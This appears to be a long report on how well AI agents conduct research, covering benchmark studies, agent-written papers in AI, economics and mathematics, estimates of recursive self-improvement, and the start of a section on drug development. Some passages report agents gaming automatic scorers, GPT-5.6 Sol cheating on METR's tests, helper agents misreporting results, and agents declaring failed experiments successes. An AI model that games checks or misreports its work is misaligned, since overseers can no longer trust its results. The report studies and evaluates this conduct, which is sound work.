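The longer a project runs, the more reliably an agent must stay within its authority. If an agent oversteps its authority once in 10,000 working hours on average, a person who uses it for an afternoon will almost certainly not see a breach. Over a 1,000-hour project, the chance of at least one breach is nearly 10%. A company running a thousand such projects at once should expect about a hundred breaches. Repeating an experiment would not undo the damage to anyone outside the laboratory.

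## How agents have done when given whole research projects

Researchers have begun to test agents by giving them a question and waiting for a finished result. The projects lasted hours or days, far less than the battery project's six months, but the agents had to choose what to try, carry it out and judge the results. In 2026 the best agents could carry out most research work that needs only a computer. They were much worse at judging the results, so they did best where a computer program could evaluate the results for them.

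### When a program keeps score

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven AI models 36 tasks in AI research and development. Each task began with working but deliberately poor software. An agent had between two and 12 hours to improve it, and a program then scored the final version from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting version and an expert's solution. The tasks involved developing AI models, speeding up computer systems, solving puzzles or writing code for graphics chips. Each model attempted every task three times, making 756 runs, and the evaluation cost about $100,000.

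Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score, 0.739, and the weakest model scored 0.237 lower. The gap between the top and bottom models shrank to 0.122 when only each model's best attempt at each task was counted. Weaker models could often find a good solution but couldn't do so reliably. Running an agent several times and keeping the best result is an easy fix when a program can score the results, but otherwise somebody has to work out which one is best.

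Li and colleagues also used fixed rules to score how the agents worked. All seven models scored between 0.88 and 0.97 for execution, which measures whether their changes ran and gave correct results. They scored between 0.47 and 0.61 for solution framing, which measures how high an agent's best result rose and how early. The execution scores show that most of the agents' changes worked. The lower framing scores don't prove that agents are worse at choosing what to try than at executing it, because the two scales measure different things and a hard task lowers the framing score even for an agent that chooses well.

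Another experiment tested whether agents learn as they go. Halfway through a run, Li and colleagues erased an agent's memory and notes but kept its current solution, then compared its next version with the one it produced with its memory intact. Six of the seven models did better on average when they kept their memory. Lessons from one task helped less reliably on another. DeepSeek V4 Pro's average score rose by 0.093, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. Opus 4.7 learned on one task to store results for reuse, then spent six rounds doing the same on another task, where it only added work because almost every input was new.

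Few of the solutions contained a new idea. Li and colleagues took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and had Claude Opus 4.8 sort them by type. People then reviewed every solution it had labelled novel, and only three kept the label. The largest group, 111 solutions, combined several known techniques. Another 16 exploited a weakness in the scoring, and GPT-5.5 produced half of those. Li and colleagues conclude that today's agents work "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers".

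The count of three would be more informative with a human comparison. An expert given 12 hours to make a program faster would also use known techniques, because they usually work. The result shows that agents rarely invent anything when they don't have to, but it doesn't show that they are unable to.

### When researchers are the judges

When a program scores a task, someone has already defined what counts as success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without that help in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*. They gave an agent the central question of a research paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the result. They call this a shadow evaluation. The agent cannot look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

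They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model that analyses tables. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model, graphics processors for experiments and full web access. It could also create helper agents and send its drafts to AI reviewers.

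The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed collaborators beforehand, and nine of the 11 who answered had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

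The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. But the agents tested those ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial data and dropped them when they failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who graded the paper, called that conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

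AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults. Over about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than starting again, and both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The reviews therefore don't show that AI can already recognise bad research and only has to learn to act on the criticism.

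There are other reasons for caution. Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges knew that AI had written them. The agents had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had failed. Several leading members of the team are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly, which they acknowledge could have affected the study's design. Lack of time or money is less likely to explain the faults, because the agents left so much of both unused. A rerun of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's own agent software, showed nearly all the same faults. That agent did find real data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days and had little left when it found something worth testing properly.

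Some AI-written papers have passed peer review. The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, submitted three papers to a conference workshop in 2025, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Such successes are hard to interpret because developers can submit many papers and report only those that get in. Human review is also inconsistent. When the NeurIPS conference gave the same papers to two committees, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that The AI Scientist's papers improve with each generation of models and are approaching the borderline for workshop acceptance, as scored by the project's own automated reviewer.

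*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports on four research projects attempted by a chain of six AI agents. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude models wrote the code. Starting from more than 135 published papers, Trehan and Chopra narrowed the agents' ideas to four, partly on the advice of the original papers' authors. Three of the projects failed while the agents were building or evaluating the experiments. The fourth, about detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training, was one of 48 papers accepted from 254 valid submissions to Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors.

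Trehan and Chopra list six ways in which the agents went wrong:

- They fell back on outdated software and standard data formats from their training, even when their instructions said otherwise.
- They replaced difficult methods with simpler ones. One agent had completed 1% of its training steps when it dropped the planned method for a standard one, which it described as more efficient.
- They lost track of earlier decisions and settings as a project grew longer.
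- They declared success when an experiment had plainly failed.
- They lacked the practical knowledge that papers leave out. In one case, agents went on testing a hypothesis although the method they were comparing against performed 95% below its published level.
- They designed weak experiments, such as one that rested on a single random run.

### Economics papers by the thousand

Economics offers far more examples, because much of its research needs only public data and a computer. David Yanagizawa-Drott of the University of Zurich runs a programme called Autonomous Policy Evaluation (APE). Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes how Claude Opus 4.6 generates a question, fetches the data, runs the analysis and writes the paper. Eleven models from seven providers rank the ideas, review the drafts and audit the code. One of the papers found that Switzerland's ban on second homes substantially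 reduced investment in construction.

Yanagizawa-Drott and his colleague Olaf Willner used an AI verifier to check 1,000 of these papers. All contained errors, and 842 had at least one severe error, in some cases bad enough to invalidate the main result. The Economist reported this in an article republished by the Hindustan Times. For comparison, it had Refine, a firm that verifies research, check 100 papers written by humans. Refine picked these at random from papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in the first nine months of 2026, and found a grave error in one in ten.

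The two sets of papers were checked differently, so the results don't establish that agents make eight times as many serious mistakes as economists. Refine used several AI models and then had a person review the serious errors, which would have removed some false alarms. The APE papers had only an AI verifier, and one checker's "severe" may not match the other's "grave". The articles in top journals had also been through referees, who reject most submissions and demand corrections to the rest, while the APE papers had not. Economists' unpublished first drafts would make a fairer comparison.

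The choice of checker can greatly change the result. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 errors. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all cases where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not measure how often the systems raised false alarms.

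Error rates for published papers also depend on what counts as an error. *Mass Reproducibility and Replicability* (Brodeur, Mikola and Cook, 2024) found coding errors in about a quarter of 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. Refine's co-founder Ben Golub said that it found problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed, according to Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026). In the newer check of 100 papers, Refine flagged 4,158 issues of all sizes, about 42 per paper. Even if that check missed seven out of ten papers with a grave error, the true share of papers with one would be about a third. The APE papers are therefore probably worse than published ones, but nobody knows by how much.

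Jason Furman, a former chief White House economist, has a much higher opinion of AI's accuracy. In *AI economic research is getting really good* (Irwin 2026), he says that AI papers checked by other agents are more factually reliable than any human's. He offers no count to support this, and he may have used newer models and supervised them more closely. Even a paper that reports every number correctly can still mistake a coincidence for the effect of a policy.

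Furman thinks AI is less creative than the best people, and Li (2026) tried to measure this in *The Ideation Bottleneck* by comparing 912 APE papers with 41 from two leading journals. Models trained on past publication decisions rated a short summary of each paper's idea, and another model rated how well the paper carried it out. The human papers scored 2.23 standard deviations higher on ideas and 0.90 higher on execution, so ideas made up about 71% of the combined gap. Only seven APE papers beat the median human paper on both. If the quality of ideas and execution were unrelated, about a quarter of the human papers would beat both medians.

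One sign of narrowness is that 74% of the APE papers used difference-in-differences, compared with 24% of the human papers. This method compares the change in a group affected by a policy with the change in an unaffected group. It suits a system that searches for policy changes to study, but it can't answer many other questions.

The comparison is unfair to AI in one respect. The human papers were sampled from prestigious journals, and Li's rating of ideas predicts which papers those journals will publish. Ordinary economists would have had a smaller lead. AI models also produced all the ratings.

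Agents also make research harder to judge, because they can quickly analyse the same data in hundreds of ways until one gives an impressive result. Nic Fishman of Harvard and Gabriel Sekeres of Cornell estimate that a reader would need 50 extra checks to guard against this when the author is human, and 7,000 when it is an agent.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can avoid much of this work by writing proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues present Lean as a remedy for the unreliability of language models. A model that is wrong most of the time can still be useful, because Lean rejects proofs with gaps.

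If each attempt at an open problem costs $2,000 and one in 34 succeeds, each solved problem costs $68,000, assuming checking costs almost nothing. If an expert has to spend a week checking each attempt, at $3,000 a week, the cost rises to $170,000. Mistakes in checking do more harm than the expense. A reviewer who lets through one wrong proof in ten would accept about three wrong proofs for every right one. The same would happen in economics or biology if agents produced many results, few of them correct, and reviewers were only fairly good.

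OpenAI's announcements show how much formal checking helps to establish that a proof is correct. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026), published in February, presents an internal model's attempts at ten research problems and notes that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade, and it provided proofs in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no unproved steps, and anyone can download and run them. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people helped to write up the results and formalise the proofs, but the mathematical arguments came from the AI system.

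These proofs are the best evidence that agents can produce new ideas, since specialists had failed to settle the problems for years. They are weaker evidence of how often agents succeed. The software developer Simon Willison took OpenAI to mean that it had spent less than $2,000 on each solution, but he also noted that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent that much on without success (Willison, 2026). A success rate is available for Epoch AI's set of 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, of which AI solved two in a run with a fixed budget.

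In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts, written by a model it had not released. The Next Web reported that they included a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without one could contain errors. People have to check those results, and a specialist who spent a week on each of 100 manuscripts would need about two years.

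Even with a complete Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem and decide whether the result matters. In the August trial and in Epoch AI's set, people had also chosen the problems. An agent working on a known conjecture starts with a question that others already consider worth answering, and it can verify a successful proof with certainty. The battery agent has neither advantage, so mathematics is a poor guide to how soon agents could run laboratory projects.

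### Which weaknesses are shrinking

Trehan and Chopra used models from 2025 and Kirgis and colleagues used models from mid-2026, so their trials offer a rough comparison between generations.

| Stage | Trehan and Chopra | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing | People narrowed the ideas to four | First ideas resembled the experts' own, but the agents had no good replacements when these failed |
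| Executing | Three of four projects failed | Agents completed all the engineering |
| Judging | Agents declared failed experiments a success | Agents admitted failures but drew sweeping conclusions from weak tests |
| Following the plan | Agents forgot settings and decisions | Agents ignored page limits and rules on how long to explore |

Agents have improved most at execution, and work on reproducing published results also suggests this. In an experiment led by Brodeur and described in a 2025 manuscript, AI-led teams reproduced only 37% of results, well behind human teams working with or without AI. More recently, Benjamin Kohler of ETH Zürich and colleagues had AI rebuild 48 social-science studies from the raw data and a description of the method. Where the results differed from the originals, the AI and the human authors were at fault about equally often, though the humans were at fault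 more often when the model was better.

Agents also seem to exaggerate less. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents had hidden or misrepresented results in the final papers. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the lead agent caught it each time. But those agents had no scoring program to exploit, whereas the 16 shortcuts that Li and colleagues found and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests occurred on tasks with automatic scores. The better behaviour may therefore not carry over to automatically scored tasks.

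Judgment has improved least. Agents in both trials drew conclusions from experiments too small to support them, and could not tell from the evidence when they needed a new approach. More computation did not fix these problems. In a pilot with Opus 4.8's extended reasoning switched off, the literature reviews and writing were much worse than in the full trial, but the main faults were the same. When Kirgis and colleagues asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to study the pilot runs and improve the agents' instructions, it made sweeping changes based on a single run.

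Agents also still struggle to find errors in other people's work. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, asked Opus 4.8 and two other models to check published theory papers he knew contained mistakes. He concluded that AI makes it easier to examine a suspected flaw but cannot reliably replace the person who suspects it. Teams of agents that check one another do better, though not perfectly. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a system that reanalyses finance papers, with a separate agent auditing each step. In the first round, one auditor found errors that needed fixing in 49 papers. After the last round, 108 serious problems remained across 69 papers, 14 of which could change an estimate.

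The trials used different tasks, software and judges as well as different models, so the comparison between model generations is only suggestive. It may also be out of date, because none of the open-ended AI research projects used GPT-6 Astra, and METR's staff saw newer models improve at designing tests of AI, though they found none of the designs useful.

If agents' judgment continues to lag behind their execution, it will limit the gains from better execution, just as slow data collection would. Fishman and Sekeres estimate that an agent's work needs far more checking than a person's, so this bottleneck could get worse as agents produce more.

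How much this matters for AI development depends on how much of that work can be scored. An agent can measure whether a change makes a model train faster, and agents are already good at improving a measured result. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much of frontier AI development consists of such tasks and how much depends on open-ended research.

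## AI research

Most writers who expect automated research to speed itself up think this will happen first in AI research. An AI developer can change a training method, try it on a small model and often see the result within hours, whereas battery researchers have to wait for their cells to wear out. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give three more reasons: many AI research tasks have a clear measure of success, AI companies have better data on their own work than on anyone else's, and a company that automated its own work would gain a large advantage over competitors.

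The results also feed back into research quickly. A company can use better software almost at once to run more AI researchers on the chips it already owns, while faster chips take years to design and manufacture.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the daily work of 20 million AI researchers, though they say the figure could be ten times too high or too low. The leading AI companies now employ thousands. The calculation starts from an estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. It then divides that by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on one set of AI research tasks. This assumes that AI systems as good as the best researchers would cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI would use none of its chips to serve customers. Twenty million researchers would also duplicate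 much of each other's work.

### From algorithms to capabilities and back

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, most of them at universities, trace the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, and try to measure it. They start with algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a model needs less computing to reach a given level of ability. Better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, about 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. Better algorithms also let researchers train a more capable model on the same chips, and that model helps them find still better algorithms.

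The strength of this loop is the product of three elasticities:

- **The return to research** is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1.
- **The response of capabilities to efficiency** is how much better a model gets when its algorithms improve. They measure this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
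- **The response of research effort to capabilities** is how much more research a company gets done when its models gain a point on the index. There is almost no direct evidence on this.

Cunningham and colleagues therefore calculate how large the third elasticity would have to be. With a return of 1, AI progress accelerates by itself if each doubling of efficiency more than doubles research effort. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by roughly 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

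The only available estimate of the actual figure is indirect. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey the company published with Claude Mythos Preview that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At 15% per point, productivity would have risen more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is not yet accelerating by itself but could start soon.

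### How far to trust the 9%

Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure reflects engineers' beliefs about their own work and comes from a company that sells the tool. The calculation also combines data on two different models, since the survey was about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

Even if engineers were four times as productive, research effort would rise by less, because research also needs computing. Researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, according to a 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. If labour counts for a third of research effort, quadrupling labour productivity raises total research effort by only 59%, or 3% per point.

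However, the recent return per point could be higher than the average over all 16 points. If productivity doubled over the first 11 points and again over the last five, each of those last five added about 15%, which is the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising.

The threshold is no more certain, because it depends on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and the estimates in the paper's own review differ widely. The table shows how the threshold changes if research effort keeps tripling.

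| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

If the tenfold estimate is right, 9% per point is already more than enough. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort grew faster but produced the same progress, the return would be lower and the threshold higher. The gap between 9% and 15% is therefore weak evidence that the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

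The calculation also leaves out the investment loop, in which revenue from better models pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues exclude it because it is slower, though they say it is clearly already operating inside AI companies.

### If AI did all the research

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked what would happen after full automation. If every doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, the second and third elasticities multiply to 1, and progress accelerates whenever the return to research is above 1. To estimate this return, they compared how fast software had improved in particular fields with how fast research input had grown. Their estimates range from 1 to 4, according to a comparison in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Eth and Davidson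 concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

Later estimates mostly fall in the lower half of that range. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate the return at 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Their interval runs from 1.07 to 3.21 for language models and extends below 1 for computer vision.

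Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's results to estimate how quickly AI progress would speed up. They assume that AI does all the research, that nothing else holds it back, and that software efficiency first doubles in four and a half months. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After about a year and a half, AI progress would be ten times as fast as it is today.

That speed depends on a doubtful estimate of λ. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives a λ of 1.4, which means that twice as many researchers would make discoveries 2.6 times as fast. Growth models normally put λ at 1 or below. With the same return to research, the tenfold speed-up would take almost two years if λ were 1 and about three years if it were 0.6.

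The estimated return could also be wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that software improved while companies were buying far more chips, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the chips, which would make the true return lower. Estimates that leave out improvements made after a model's main training could be too low. Ho and Whitfill also measured research labour by counting published authors, which could bias the result in either direction.

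Tadepalli objects that in models of this kind, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates an AI system's efficiency (how much work it gets from a chip on tasks it can already do) from its capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). With a fixed number of chips and human researchers, progress accelerates by itself only if both improve fast enough. The tasks left to people limit progress unless AI gains new capabilities, and as it gains them, the same chips have to cover more tasks, which requires more efficiency.

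Tadepalli estimates an efficiency return of 1.07 and a capability return of 3.45. Both have to exceed 1, so the efficiency return is barely high enough. The capability estimate is based on METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in its suite. By this estimate, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research hours still left to people.

In simulations that varied all the inputs, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of cases. Tadepalli warns against treating this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast efficiency grows, with estimates ranging from 9% a year to more than a tripling. Knowing the true growth rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

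The capability figure looks too generous because it assumes that a task is automated once a model can complete tasks of that length half the time, and that METR's tidy tasks are typical of AI research. Extra AI labour may also be worth less than the efficiency figure implies. In METR's trial on speeding up the training of a small language model, agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements at much higher levels of spending.

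### Chips, scale, data and time

AI researchers need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. Experiments took about 90% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, and final training runs the other 10%. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays fixed, each can run only a thousandth as many experiments of the same size. Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, so its 49% figure does not reflect this bottleneck.

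In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing. Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive. The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion, according to Chan and colleagues. More efficient algorithms would not by themselves remove the problem, because they reduce the computing needed for experiments and full training runs in the same proportion, so a test close to full scale would still take up the same share of a company's chips.

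Nobody has shown that experiments must be that large. A method that works in a small model may fail in a big one, but researchers can already use very small models to predict some results for large ones, and more research could improve those predictions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare the teams' progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the chips or both.

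A related difficulty is that many algorithms are useful only at large scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from changes that help more as training runs get bigger, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That factor of 2.6 is about 9% a year, a small fraction of the usual estimates of software progress.

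If future algorithms are like past ones, a company with a fixed number of chips would soon get little from further discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that future algorithms may differ, because companies were expanding their training runs throughout the period and so had much more reason to look for algorithms that suited large runs than for others. With a fixed number of chips, they would start looking for methods that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

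Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers get around the shortage by having a model make many attempts at a problem and learn from those that succeed. The same method suits much of AI research, because an agent can test a change and measure the result.

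Better data may also account for much of what people call algorithmic progress, as Beren Millidge argued in the 2025 essay *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Removing bad text from a model's training data probably brings only a one-time gain, as Cunningham and colleagues note, but companies can keep producing new practice problems, and AI systems could help write them.

Training a leading model can take three months or more. If every generation took that long, there could be at most four a year, however good the AI researchers became. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes feedback loops of different lengths. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades, while improving the way models train takes months. An agent can rewrite the software around its model in seconds, but it would soon run out of improvements unless the model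 also changed. Developers could also keep improving one model after its main training instead of starting again, although nobody knows how much better it would get.

### What the companies report

Companies that sell AI have the best information about automated AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the company hands a growing share of AI development to its own systems and that this speeds up the work. Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic approved in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. This increase shows how widely engineers use Claude but reveals little about the pace of research, since code is only one part of the work.

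Tadepalli describes a broader measure that Anthropic published in September 2026. The company sorted its research and development on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far Claude had automated it. Claude "leads" work when it does the work itself and people supervise only at a high level. By August, it led 26% of the work, up from under 1% early in the year.

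Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models for the ratings. It published only totals, so outsiders cannot check how each task was rated. Staff time is also a poor guide to importance, because a decision that takes an hour can determine the direction of a month's work. If the 26% is right, the task model with an elasticity of 0.5 gives a fairly modest gain. Even if Claude did that work at unlimited speed, research output would rise by 35% if people kept to their other tasks, or by 83% if the people Claude replaced could move to the remaining tasks.

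Anthropic estimated that doubling its pace of progress would require a roughly 40-fold increase in researchers' productivity, about ten times the fourfold increase it observed with Mythos Preview, and it did not claim that the model had doubled its pace. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and also doubts that productivity rose fourfold. Its author guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about five times as fast. A model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would put the figure at around eight. If the pace of progress is a simple power of researchers' speed, a true fourfold gain would make progress 1.8 times as fast by Redwood's guess, 1.6 times by the AI Futures figure and 1.3 times by Anthropic's.

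In a study inside Anthropic, METR found that the company's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before. According to the website Globaia, METR used internal data, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, and would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3-fold or 3-fold. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause.

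This is much better evidence than a survey of engineers and suggests that Anthropic's earlier estimate was too cautious. But METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where AI does best. It also found that the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. A company could also work twice as fast without continuing to accelerate.

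Faster progress can also have other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose about 90% faster from April 2024 than before. This speedup began well before AI did much research on its own, and Epoch AI notes that it roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length. A later Epoch AI update put the rise at about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, close to its earlier estimate of 15, so the industry as a whole shows no clear second acceleration.

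In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction to complete well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that, by OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the agents' successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

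Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. This need not contradict the company's claim about its intern, because a system can do more of the well-defined work every month while making little progress on the problems that hold researchers up. Cunningham and colleagues report that models usually beat people who have eight to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 Astra still fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days.

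The companies have a stake in how these figures look. Signs of rapid automation attract investors and customers, and also support Anthropic's and OpenAI's calls for regulation or a slower pace. Chan and colleagues are not wholly independent either, since the paper's 22 authors include Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They nevertheless recommend that governments consider requiring companies to report standard measures of automation. The most useful measure would be how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers, because the return to research depends on this split.

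### Gains that stay narrow

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help it produce things of value in the rest of the economy. A feedback loop in AI research needs only the narrow ones, so AI could keep getting better at making models train faster without getting much better at running a factory or a clinical trial.

Even within AI research, AI may improve only some parts of model training, and the other parts then limit the total gain. Some gains are also limited in themselves. For example, chip software that already gets half the performance the hardware allows can improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up until the parts AI hasn't improved become the bottleneck.

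Common measures of AI progress could miss some differences in ability between AI systems and people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* considers what would happen if METR's time horizon became infinite. The AI system would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in the test, however long they were, but it might still be worse than people at learning from few examples or thinking of something new.

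Narrow progress could still spread. While trying to raise its test scores, an AI system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while people use it. Cunningham and colleagues mention both possibilities, and either would make AI more useful in fields where data are scarce. Without such a discovery, they expect rapid progress in mathematics, software and other work that a computer can check, and slow progress in less self-contained fields. Chan and colleagues give biology as an example, because progress there may depend on real-world results that are noisier and take more time and money to obtain.

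## Biotechnology research

A drug company may wait ten years to learn whether a drug works, because it has to treat patients and see what happens to them. Biotechnology also includes crops, industrial enzymes and laboratory methods, but drug research has the best records of length, cost and failure rate, so it is the best case for estimating how much AI could speed up research.

### From target to approval

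A drug project starts with a target, a molecule in the body (usually a protein) that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then alter the compound until it is potent and the body absorbs it well. The resulting candidate goes through safety tests in animals and then three phases of human trials. Phase I tests for side effects in a small group, often healthy volunteers. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether the drug helps patients, and phase III repeats that test in more patients. A regulator then reviews the evidence.

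Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly published a widely used breakdown of these stages in *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (2010).

| Stage | Main kind of work | Years | Cost per project | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a compound that acts on the target | Reasoning and laboratory work | 1 | $1 million | 80% |
| Turning it into a promising series | Reasoning and laboratory work | 1.5 | $2.5 million | 75% |
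| Refining the best compounds | Reasoning and laboratory work | 2 | $10 million | 85% |
| Animal safety tests | Laboratory work and waiting for animals | 1 | $5 million | 69% |
| Phase I | Waiting for volunteers' bodies | 1.5 | $15 million | 54% |
| Phase II | Waiting for patients' bodies | 2.5 | $40 million | 34% |
| Phase III | Waiting for patients' bodies | 2.5 | $150 million | 70% |
| Review and launch | Reasoning and paperwork | 1.5 | $40 million | 91% |

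On these figures, a company has to start about 24 projects for each drug it gets approved. Including the failures, each approved drug costs $873 million, or about twice that if the company also counts the return its money could have earned elsewhere.

More recent success rates are lower. The American trade group BIO estimated that 7.9% of the drugs that entered phase I between 2011 and 2020 would reach the market, compared with 12% in the table. Phase II was again the worst stage. About 71% of drugs failed there, most often because they did not help patients enough.

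### Eighty times fewer drugs per dollar

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, a total fall of about 80-fold. Jack Scannell and colleagues described the decline in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012) and named it Eroom's law, which is Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. Research productivity in the whole American economy fell more slowly, halving every 13 years.

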